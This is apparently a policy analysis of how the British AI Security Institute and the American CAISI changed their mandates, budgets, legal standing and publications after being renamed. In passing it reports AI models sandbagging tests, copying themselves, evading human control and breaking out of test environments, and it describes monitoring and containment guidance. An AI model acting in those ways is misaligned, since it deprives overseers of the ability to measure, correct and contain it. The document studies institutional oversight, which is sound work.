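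- Its control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators, and tests whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. The team concentrates on models that AI companies use inside their own systems, where they might reach sensitive code.
- Its alignment team looks for ways to guarantee that systems stay honest even when they become more capable than people.

The institute was especially worried about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model can hide a dangerous ability, testers will not know that precautions are needed. Anyone who, like Barten, wanted the institute to declare that AI had come too close to loss of control would want it to research sandbagging. The institute was still allowed to do so after Britain renamed it.

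### Defence work and the Anthropic agreement

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different worry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the dangers of this, such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data from a military model. But she warned against superficial checks that would give such systems a "clean chit" too early, and wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

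The documents are a partial answer to her argument. DSIT had planned from the beginning to draw on the defence and security agencies, and the job it announced in 2025 was to assess the risks of frontier AI, not to approve it for military use. In the founding papers, DSIT and the institute said that the tests would never designate a system as "safe". Kyle did not repeat this in Munich in February 2025, and instead said that testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation".

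Khlaaf's demand for distance from industry got no answer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) records that Kyle and Amodei signed the agreement on 13 February, the day before the renaming. Anthropic said it would focus on how its model Claude could improve online government services. Meyer reported that the agreement was not exclusive, and the government mentioned no financial terms. The agreement came from the department's new Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from the institute. That separation has some value, but both report to the same minister, and neither the press release nor Kyle's speech, letter or statement describes any safeguard between them.

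### Was Britain following Washington?

Meyer also thought the new mission was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The strongest evidence was that it came just after Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 61 signatories in *France's AI Action Summit*.

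The two governments gave different reasons for refusing to sign. American officials reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and inclusivity. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Birtwistle said it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with.

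*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, interprets the refusal more favourably. It suggests that the refusal and continued investment in the institute could together show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Kyle gave a similar account in an ITN interview posted by Brooksl. He said that the Paris text had not dealt with his national security concerns, and that the new name was a way of "being honest" with the public about the institute's existing work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers.

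Both sides can find support in the mandate. Dropping bias and saying the institute would not work on free speech would have pleased the new administration in Washington. But Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and a minister copying him closely would probably not have called loss of control catastrophic three days later. Any American influence shows more clearly in the name and the press release than in the research.

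### Who would hear a warning

For anyone who relies on official warnings, the most worrying change was in what the institute would publish, though it attracted less attention than the change on bias. In 2023 DSIT promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and said findings would be shared with the public, among others, where appropriate. By early 2024 the institute expected to publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on commercial secrets and national security matters. In Munich Kyle said "we can't discuss these results publicly" and promised to share them with Britain's allies.

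It is not clear how much he meant to cover. He had just told the audience that he had instructed the institute to test models from every country, so he may have been thinking of foreign models such as DeepSeek's, where the findings could have intelligence value. He was also willing to publish general findings, and had announced minutes earlier that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. But he did not name the models, as he would have to do to warn that a particular company's model had crossed a risk threshold.

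The institute's research agenda listed three main ways it expected to have an effect: informing policymakers, developing international standards, and working with AI companies as an independent technical partner. It did not list public warnings. Both founding papers had called the tests an "early warning system", but Kyle did not use that phrase in any of his explanations. None of this bans publishing, and ten months after the renaming the institute published its first public overview of two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). But the documents give the institute no right to publish a finding that its minister or a company wants to keep private.

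### Permission and practice

The British documents establish that the institute's staff may study loss of control, but a later minister could withdraw that permission as informally as Kyle set the new priorities. He announced them in a speech and told Onwurah that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere. The institute acknowledged in its agenda that its programme had changed in response to government priorities as well as to changes in AI.

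Texts are much poorer evidence of what staff are doing. Those from February, for example, made the criminal misuse team look more established than it was. Kyle announced its launch on 14 February. By May the institute had described an experiment in which it asked various models questions about crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer undetected, and used another model to grade how much help each one gave. It acknowledged that the tests covered only text and single questions, and measured only whether the model complied. In July it was still advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

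Kyle's remarks were misleading in the other direction about persuasion. He did not mention it, but it had a full section in the research agenda three months later. The institute left its chemistry and biology research out of the agenda, explaining that the work was too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. Outsiders can see that the institute has permission to work on the weapons risks Kyle put at the top of his list, but not what it planned to do.

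## What the American documents changed

The British institute kept researching loss of control after it was renamed, but the topic disappeared from the American documents for a while. Howard Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025, published by the US Department of Commerce, gives the renamed center six tasks, none of which mentions loss of control. How much that omission matters depends on what the Biden administration had asked the institute to do.

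### The mandate under Biden

Biden's order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, and gave three examples. A model might help people with little expertise make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control or oversight by deceiving people. The third example describes loss of control without using the term.

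The institute published its strategic vision in May 2024. According to a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, its two core principles were that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. In the release, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, argued that "safety fosters innovation". The vision's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the organisations at home and abroad that would carry it out. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had described a similar purpose that March. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she stressed reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real.

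The institute's testing was narrower than its vision. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. The memorandum directed it to check whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. A month later the institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). So the American institute, like the British one, had begun to shift towards national security before the government dropped "safety" from its name.

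### The six tasks

The first task is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's standards were voluntary under Biden too, but the guidelines are now meant to improve the "security" of AI systems. That word easily covers agent hijacking but is a poorer fit for guidance on checking whether a model is honest with its own operators, since in that case nobody has attacked the system.

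The second task covers voluntary agreements with developers and tests of abilities that may threaten national security. On this task, the statement mostly continues the 2024 memorandum, including the center's role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It doesn't specify that the tests should take place before a model's release, but the center kept signing agreements, so the omission seems to have had little practical effect.

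The center leads "unclassified" evaluations, so in theory it is free to publish the results, although the statement includes no request to do so. Another agency would probably handle a finding that rests on secret information, such as details of weapons design. The center must also concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Demonstrable" more naturally describes a risk that testers can show in an experiment than a harm that has already happened. Lutnick can hardly have meant the latter, because his own list includes biosecurity and nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with a chatbot's help. On the first reading, a model that deliberately failed a test or copied itself to another machine would count, and the words "such as" allow for dangers that are not on the list. Staff could therefore study loss of control without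 disobeying Lutnick. They would have a hard time insisting on it if a manager called the risk speculative, whereas British staff could quote Kyle's speech in Munich.

Two of the tasks concern foreign systems. The center compares the abilities of American and adversary models and tracks how widely people adopt foreign ones. It also looks for security flaws, foreign influence, backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Covert behavior is a large part of what loss-of-control researchers look for, but this task covers only foreign models. The statement's introduction also covers "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems developed in the US, so the center may look for hidden behavior in an American model, though it has no specific instruction to do so.

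The fifth task, coordinating with other agencies, continues the 2024 taskforce under another heading. The last task is the main change. The center must represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work for American dominance of international standards. Nextgov described this as a new international focus. Under Biden, the institute's international work had focused on cooperating with allied countries on safety.

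This last task gives the center a conflict of interest. A published finding that an American model was dangerous would help a European regulator justify restricting it, and the center is supposed to argue against such restrictions when they are excessive. The center could accept some restrictions without breaking its mandate, because the mandate opposes "unnecessary" rules and a rule that answers a proven danger is not unnecessary. Still, the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require every member country to pause development on the strength of an institute's findings. The American institute would then have to trigger restrictions on American companies while also having a mandate to oppose them.

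| Subject | Biden-era papers, 2023–24 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Later papers, to November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Included | Included | Included | Stayed |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Included | Included | Included | Stayed |
| Work with defence and security agencies | Included | Included | Included | Stayed |
| Guidelines and standards | For AI safety | For AI security | For AI security | Stayed, with a narrower aim |
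| Models that evade human control | Included | Not mentioned | Research on control; guidance on agents that act without instruction | Disappeared, then partly returned |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Included | Absent | Absent from the task lists | Dropped |
| Fairness | In the agreement with partners | Absent | One consortium group on bias | Dropped at the center |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Two tasks | Included | Added |
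| Foreign governments | Cooperation on safety | Resistance to "burdensome" rules | The same, alongside joint testing with Britain | Changed direction |

### Continuity or retreat?

Both sides of the argument in June 2025 could find support in this table. On the side of continuity, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the attention to risks in "both domestic and foreign models", as MacKenzie reported, and the text does cover those risks. The group also pointed out that NIST's AI evaluation work began under the first Trump administration, so Lutnick could keep it without adopting a Biden idea. Carson was less sure about the center's strength, and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

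Nextgov gave more weight to the change of purpose. It reported that guidelines and testing would continue, but that the center would also support the light-touch regulation the administration favored. That emphasis fits the last task and Lutnick's own remarks, but it would be too strong as a description of the tests themselves, because the weapons and cyber work hardly changed.

Lutnick's earlier signals were also mixed. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, which Fortune (2025) found hard to square with reports of coming cuts at the institute. A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director described the change to the agency's advisory committee. According to his slides (NIST, 2025), the center would be industry's main point of contact and would stay within NIST. The slides left out the complaint about censorship and the job of resisting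 foreign rules. This fits the idea that officials used a new name to protect old work, though a few slides are thin evidence of anyone's motives.

### What NIST told its partners

NIST had begun to change its vocabulary three months before Lutnick spoke. The institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, whose members sign a cooperative research agreement. In March 2025 a Wired story, also published by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the development of tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling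 synthetic content.

The wording came from the White House. Trump's January 2025 order had called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Axios, 2025). In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. That supports Wired's account of where the pressure came from, but it doesn't independently confirm each deletion.

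A scientist can measure ideological bias in much the same way as unfair treatment. The British career-advice study varied the teenager, and a study of political slant could vary the party of the politician in a question. NIST's partners could therefore keep the method, but the agreement now steered them towards ideological bias.

The agreement is better evidence of political influence over wording than over results. It set out what outside partners should offer and didn't forbid the institute's own staff to study anything. But it shows that White House language could reach a scientific contract through NIST in under two months, without a new law or a public announcement.

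### New work from the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. It confirmed that the center would lead testing of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also recommended that the center evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions and publish the results "as appropriate". The passage on testing American companies' models contains no similar recommendation to publish. If the center later published more about Chinese models than American ones, that would roughly match the plan's recommendations.

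The plan told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Brookings quotes the instruction "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" and compares the administration's approach to the top-down censorship that Trump said he opposed. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported an order, signed the same day as the plan, that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots showed partisan bias, as the administration defined it. These changes were serious for people who study discrimination, but they had little to do with whether the center could test a model for dangerous abilities.

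Two other parts of the plan matter more for loss of control. One proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead with the center as a partner. The other dealt with accidents. Slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the plan's call for government to prepare "if systems fail", and its instruction that NIST, "including CAISI", should work with industry on standards for responding. So the White House gave the center a part in research on controlling AI and in planning for its failures seven weeks after Lutnick left loss of control out of his task list.

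### The consortium loses "safety" too

In May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced both the name and the new scope to the Action Plan, which called for the group to develop a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". Craig Burkhardt, by then NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". The consortium had grown from about 200 members at its start in 2024 to about 280, who had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

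NIST set up six task groups: testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. The list includes risks, and it includes bias 14 months after "AI fairness" was removed from the partners' agreement. The groups resemble the old consortium much more than the announcement does. It is harder to tell whether the groups have done much. FedScoop noted that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since 2024, so there is no earlier output to compare with future work.

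The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the American institute helped launch in November 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name. It appears in NIST's news list as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Loss of control returns as incident management

In October 2026 the center published guidance that comes closer to addressing loss of control than any of Lutnick's tasks. It wrote the guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents do things they weren't told to do. The guidance covers actions during training or testing that undermine the operator's rules or the safeguards meant to preserve human oversight. It advises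 developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

NIST presented this as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incidents. The plan therefore gave staff a White House text to cite for work that the center's own task list doesn't mention. It had also become easier to show that agents can escape their limits, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July 2026.

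By November, NIST was considering a two-part update of its main guide to computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. The other, which was less certain, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A new consortium group, Task Group 8, would study the abilities of agents and how to monitor and contain them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended the May workshop behind these plans.

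All of this treats loss of control as an accident in one company's systems, which the company should contain and report. Barten's treaty would require the institutes to judge whether AI in general had come too close to escaping human control. The American documents neither call for the center to make that judgment nor forbid it from doing so. Good records of small escapes would be useful evidence for anyone who had to make it.

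### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump gave his reason for the second renaming in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later, on the day he signed the order, he said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," as reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He did not mention safety or the center in either remark.

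The order applied to every agency, not only NIST. The NSA's AI Security Center, for example, now has "Super Intelligence" in its title. Internal NASA documents and recordings obtained for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) showed top officials pushing staff to make the changes faster. NIST's speed is therefore weak evidence of the White House's attitude to model testing.

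The text that Hindustan Times reproduced asks for a new word and also says federal agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old one in any applicable setting. It exempts existing regulations, contracts and historical documents, along with terms fixed by statute. These exemptions explain why NIST's page headed "Super intelligence" still links to the AI Risk Management Framework.

As far as the documents show, the center's tasks did not change with its name. The list on its NIST page in late November 2026 differed from Lutnick's six tasks only in using "SI" for "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The change to "NIST staff" may predate the September order, and it does not alter the work. The center's place in government was less stable. In October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior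 officials to the White House, a plan the task list does not mention.

The order could still affect the mandate by leading to a new definition. It keeps the old definition for now, but directs the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory one within 60 days, by 28 November, and to consider whether it should modify or replace the existing text. If Congress adopted a narrower definition covering only the most advanced systems, the center's task list, as written, would cover fewer models unless NIST rewrote it. A weak model with a dangerous specialty, such as designing toxins, might then be excluded.

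People outside government already use the term in other senses. Researchers normally reserve it for a system that outperforms humans at practically everything, so Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the order would cause confusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its own AI program in November but gave the phrase a third meaning. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* uses it for "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions", as opposed to chess engines and spam filters, whereas the executive order's definition can include a spam filter.

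This would complicate any warning. A declaration has to state its risk or threshold clearly, and several proposals, including the Sanders–Casar bill, use "superintelligence" for what they are meant to prevent. If the center announced tomorrow that it had found a dangerous super intelligence, listeners could not tell whether it meant a system beyond human abilities or an ordinary chatbot with a security flaw. Its scientists could avoid the problem by describing what the model did, but news headlines would be less precise.

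### The American change beside the British one

Both governments kept the tests for weapons and cyber-attacks and moved away from work on fairness. In its place, Britain had its institute study crime, another kind of harm. The United States gave its center a role in economic competition and in arguments with foreign regulators, which is closer to promoting an industry than to examining it. The center's task list also has no equivalent of the British research on how AI affects people.

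The British documents are firmer on loss of control at nearly every point. A British researcher can point to a single published agenda, while an American official today has to piece together permission to study it from several papers.

The American government started sooner after taking office than the British one and took longer. Labour had been in office for seven months when Kyle made his change, all at once. Under Trump, NIST was rewriting its partners' agreement within two months of the inauguration, and the center got its second new name eighteen months later. Critics of the British change could read most of what they objected to within a fortnight, while critics of the American one were still finding new parts of it twenty months after the first order.

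## Money, staff and legal standing

An institute's budget and staff limit how well it can study even the risks it has permission to study. Its legal standing determines how easily a minister can redirect it and whether companies have to let it test their models.

### What Britain has spent

The British institute inherited its initial funding of £100 million from the Foundation Model Taskforce. By the end of 2024, a few weeks before Kyle renamed it, the institute had 130 staff, 60 of them researchers. These figures come from ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* (2025), which also cites official documents showing a budget of £66 million for the financial year that had just begun.

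In June 2025 the Treasury's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists this as part of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last just over three and a half years, so the settlement looks more like an extension of the existing budget than a large rise. A year later the institute still reported annual funding of £66 million.

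The UK institute's technical staff probably grew. By June 2026 the institute claimed more than 100, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams, although "technical staff" may include engineers left out of the earlier count of 60 researchers. A May 2026 New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports roughly 100 employees. That would mean the institute had shrunk since 2024, so the reporter was probably counting only technical staff.

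The institute's budget does not include its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which it would otherwise have to rent or do without.

### How much of the £500 million is for testing?

The first clear increase in funding came in the autumn of 2026. Andy Burnham's government said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how the money was divided among them.

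HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a separate figure for the institute, an additional £120 million. If the £500 million includes it, as seems likely, the institute's share is 24%. The share for testing alone is probably smaller, because the £120 million also covers research and technical standards.

The published items don't add up to £500 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts at least £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue. Those two sums plus the money for the institute and biosecurity come to £479 million, or £314 million without biosecurity, which the Prime Minister's Office did not mention.

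The Prime Minister's Office also said the £500 million was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The institute alone received £240 million in June 2025, so the office must have been counting something else. The £500 million is best treated as a political total, and the £120 million as the usable figure.

The Treasury did not say how many years the testers' £120 million covers, though it gave a yearly amount for its work on jobs and a three-year period for its AI Economics Institute. Spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million. Spread over four, it would add £30 million a year.

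The industry that the institute tests supported the increase. In its Budget submission, techUK had asked for more money for the institute. Companies may value independent testing because it reassures their customers.

### What the United States has spent

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. When the loan runs out, the center's funding will return to $10 million a year unless someone replaces the money. A House bill would write the center's role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million, less than a quarter of the British institute's current budget.

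The center's headcount can only be estimated. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If that comparison assumed between 100 and 130 British staff, the American center had fewer than about 45 people. Transformer also reports a widespread view that the center's staff include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

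In its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, CAISI said that evaluators from across government may join its tests and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. A small staff did that work, so headcount alone understates what the center can do.

The effect of the staff cuts at NIST in early 2025 is harder to establish. Fortune reported then that cuts were coming at the institute. The Trump administration's first federal dismissals fell mainly on probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a post and have the weakest job protection. The institute, founded in November 2023, would have had many of them. But NIST does not seem to have published the institute's headcounts before and after the cuts, so outsiders can't tell how many people it lost. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in 2026 that testing and research were continuing as they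 had since the Biden administration. That suggests the core of the work survived, though possibly with fewer people.

The difference in resources may already affect what the two bodies find. According to Transformer, the safety documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from the American center. The companies choose what to include, so this is not a full count of either body's findings, but it is consistent with the American center having a third of the staff.

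### Why the published ratios differ

Transformer reported that the British institute had "almost six times" the American center's funding. An Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV (2026) put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Both figures can be right because Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not.

Neither gives its British figure, but £66 million roughly fits both. At the New York Times article's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, which is almost six times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. That makes $10 million closer to one-ninth of the British figure than one-eighth, so the Associated Press may have rounded or started from a slightly smaller British number. For example, £240 million spread evenly over four years is £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which is eight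 times the American $10 million.

Other comparisons mix annual funding with multi-year totals. The New York Times compared £360 million of total British backing with the $10 million that the American center would receive "this year", which would give a ratio of 48 to 1. The £360 million can't be the £240 million plus the Budget's £120 million, although the sum matches, because the article appeared months before the Budget. Mint's *AI oversight* mentioned both the £240 million and the £66 million a year, and adding them would probably count some of the money twice.

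| Period | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it | No figure |
| End of 2024 | 130 staff, 60 of them researchers | No figure |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | No figure |
| June 2025 | £240 million over several years | No figure |
| 2026, before the UK Budget | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | About $10 million, or $15 million with the loan; probably fewer than 45 staff |
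| Autumn 2026 | Additional £120 million, period not stated | About $10 million a year, not counting the loan |

The ratio of British to American funding will rise once the British increase arrives. If the £120 million covers three years, the British budget will be about $141 million a year, over nine times the American total with the loan and 14 times the total without it.

### Does the name predict the money?

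Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. By the end of 2026, one body was due a large funding increase while the other depended partly on a loan, so we can infer little about a body's capacity from the name change. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which kept the word, opened in November 2024 with seven staff and had 21 by the first half of 2025, according to ZDNet Korea. Its budget and research money came to about 18.8 billion won, or roughly £10 million at the article's exchange rate. That is about $13 million, close to the American center's funding a year later.

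The British figures count against the fear that the renaming was the first step in running the institute down. They don't show that the new name brought in the money, because the increase came some 20 months later, under a different prime minister and after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. The American figures are even weaker evidence, because without a reliable budget for the years before June 2025, nobody can tell whether the center's funding fell or had always been low.

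### Which department is responsible for the British institute?

The British institute has been part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, since July 2026. It was originally part of DSIT, which Burnham abolished when he took office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, set out the transfer of responsibility for the institute. In November, the institute's GOV.UK page listed the Cabinet Office as its parent.

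Official pages appear to disagree mainly because they date from different months. In June the institute still described itself as part of DSIT, which was correct at the time. Some confusion continued after the change. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that Chi Onwurah, the MP who had received Kyle's letter about the renaming, was asking ministers where DSIT's teams would go. She said the distribution reported in the media "remains unconfirmed". She was asking about the department as a whole, and the fact sheet had already settled the institute's place.

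The move could cost the institute some of its staff. Hogarth, still its chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million, which is more than the American center's annual budget.

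### What a minister can change

No act of Parliament sets up the British institute or protects its tasks. Kyle renamed it on his own authority, writing "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" in the statement published by UK Parliament. Burnham moved it to another department in the same way. A minister could just as easily require the institute to clear its reports with his office.

In the United States, NIST has a basis in law, so the president can't abolish it by announcement as Burnham abolished DSIT. But CAISI, the center inside NIST, has no such protection. Lutnick assigned its role by directive. In April 2026 the White House removed a new head of the center after four days in the job. In May, CAISI said it had renegotiated its earlier testing agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

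Congress decides the center's appropriation, which gives the center one advantage over its British counterpart. An administration annoyed by a report would need help from legislators to change the sum. In Britain, the government that a warning would embarrass also proposes the institute's budget and usually has a majority in Parliament to pass it. The institute's multi-year settlement gives some protection, since cutting the settlement midway would attract attention.

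Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British institute's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described its job as "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious emerging risks. In August 2026, after the agent incidents, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would look at regulation to force testing before release if that proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Transformer notes that nobody in the US federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the American center.

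### Testers inside departments with other jobs

The American center is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission, according to Transformer, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department because this mission could conflict with testing AI for danger.

The Cabinet Office has a similar conflict. According to the July fact sheet, it is now responsible for AI strategy, for spreading AI through the Civil Service and for the institute. A new AI Taskforce, in the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, is meant to pursue AI's opportunities for growth. If the institute found a serious danger in a model that British departments were adopting, the Cabinet Office would be responsible for both the finding and the adoption programme. But the institute is now closer to the prime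 minister, who has more power than a technology secretary to act on a warning.

Since the reorganisation, the government has continued both to test AI companies and to do business with them, an overlap already visible in DSIT's 2025 agreement with Anthropic. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, copied a letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Raconteur reported that these two departments now share control of the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. Under the Budget package that gave the institute its £120 million, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits don't go to the institute, but they would make a bad finding about either company more awkward for ministers.

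## What each institute published before and after

An institute's staff go on publishing for years after a minister renames it. The most useful publications to look for after the change are results about named models from companies that the institute's own government cares about.

### Two joint reports from 2024

Under their old names, the two institutes jointly tested two American models before release. They published results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 that December. They compared each model with older ones on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For the hacking part of the o1 test, the American team used 40 public exercises in which a model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model. The testers also tried to get around Claude 3.5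 Sonnet's built-in safeguards and succeeded in most cases.

The institutes called these findings preliminary and did not declare either model dangerous, but they told the public that outsiders could defeat the safeguards on a named American company's flagship product. It is fair to judge their later publications by that standard.

In a NIST exercise in October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking Meta's Llama model and three other companies' AI tools, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. According to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), NIST had finished a report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term but had not published it by August 2025, because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. MPost is a minor outlet and did not identify who made the decision. If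 its account is right, this looks like the anticipatory caution that Weingast and Moran described. Officials may have misjudged the administration's policies, since the AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a very similar exercise.

The US center was also slow to release its results on a Chinese model. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that the center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Few findings would have been more welcome in Washington than weaknesses in a Chinese model, so a long delay is poor evidence that anyone wanted to hide a result.

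### What Britain published under the new name

The UK institute published more after February 2025 than before, and on most of the subjects in its research agenda.

| Subject | Public work after February 2025 | Does the institute name the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3; comparison of open and closed models | Yes |
| Chemistry and biology | Trends across many models | Mostly not |
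| Loss of control | Trends in self-copying ability; a study of sandbagging | Mostly not |
| Persuasion | Large experiments, published in *Science* | Yes |
| Safeguards | Trends across many models; flaws reported to developers | Mostly not, though developers name some |
| Alignment | Grants to outside researchers | Not applicable |

The broadest of these publications is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. On hacking tasks that an apprentice could do, the models' average success rate rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. On tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The self-copying tasks are simplified and cover only parts of the process, so a model that passes them could still fail to spread in the real world. No other official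 body had published a measurement of this part of the loss-of-control problem.

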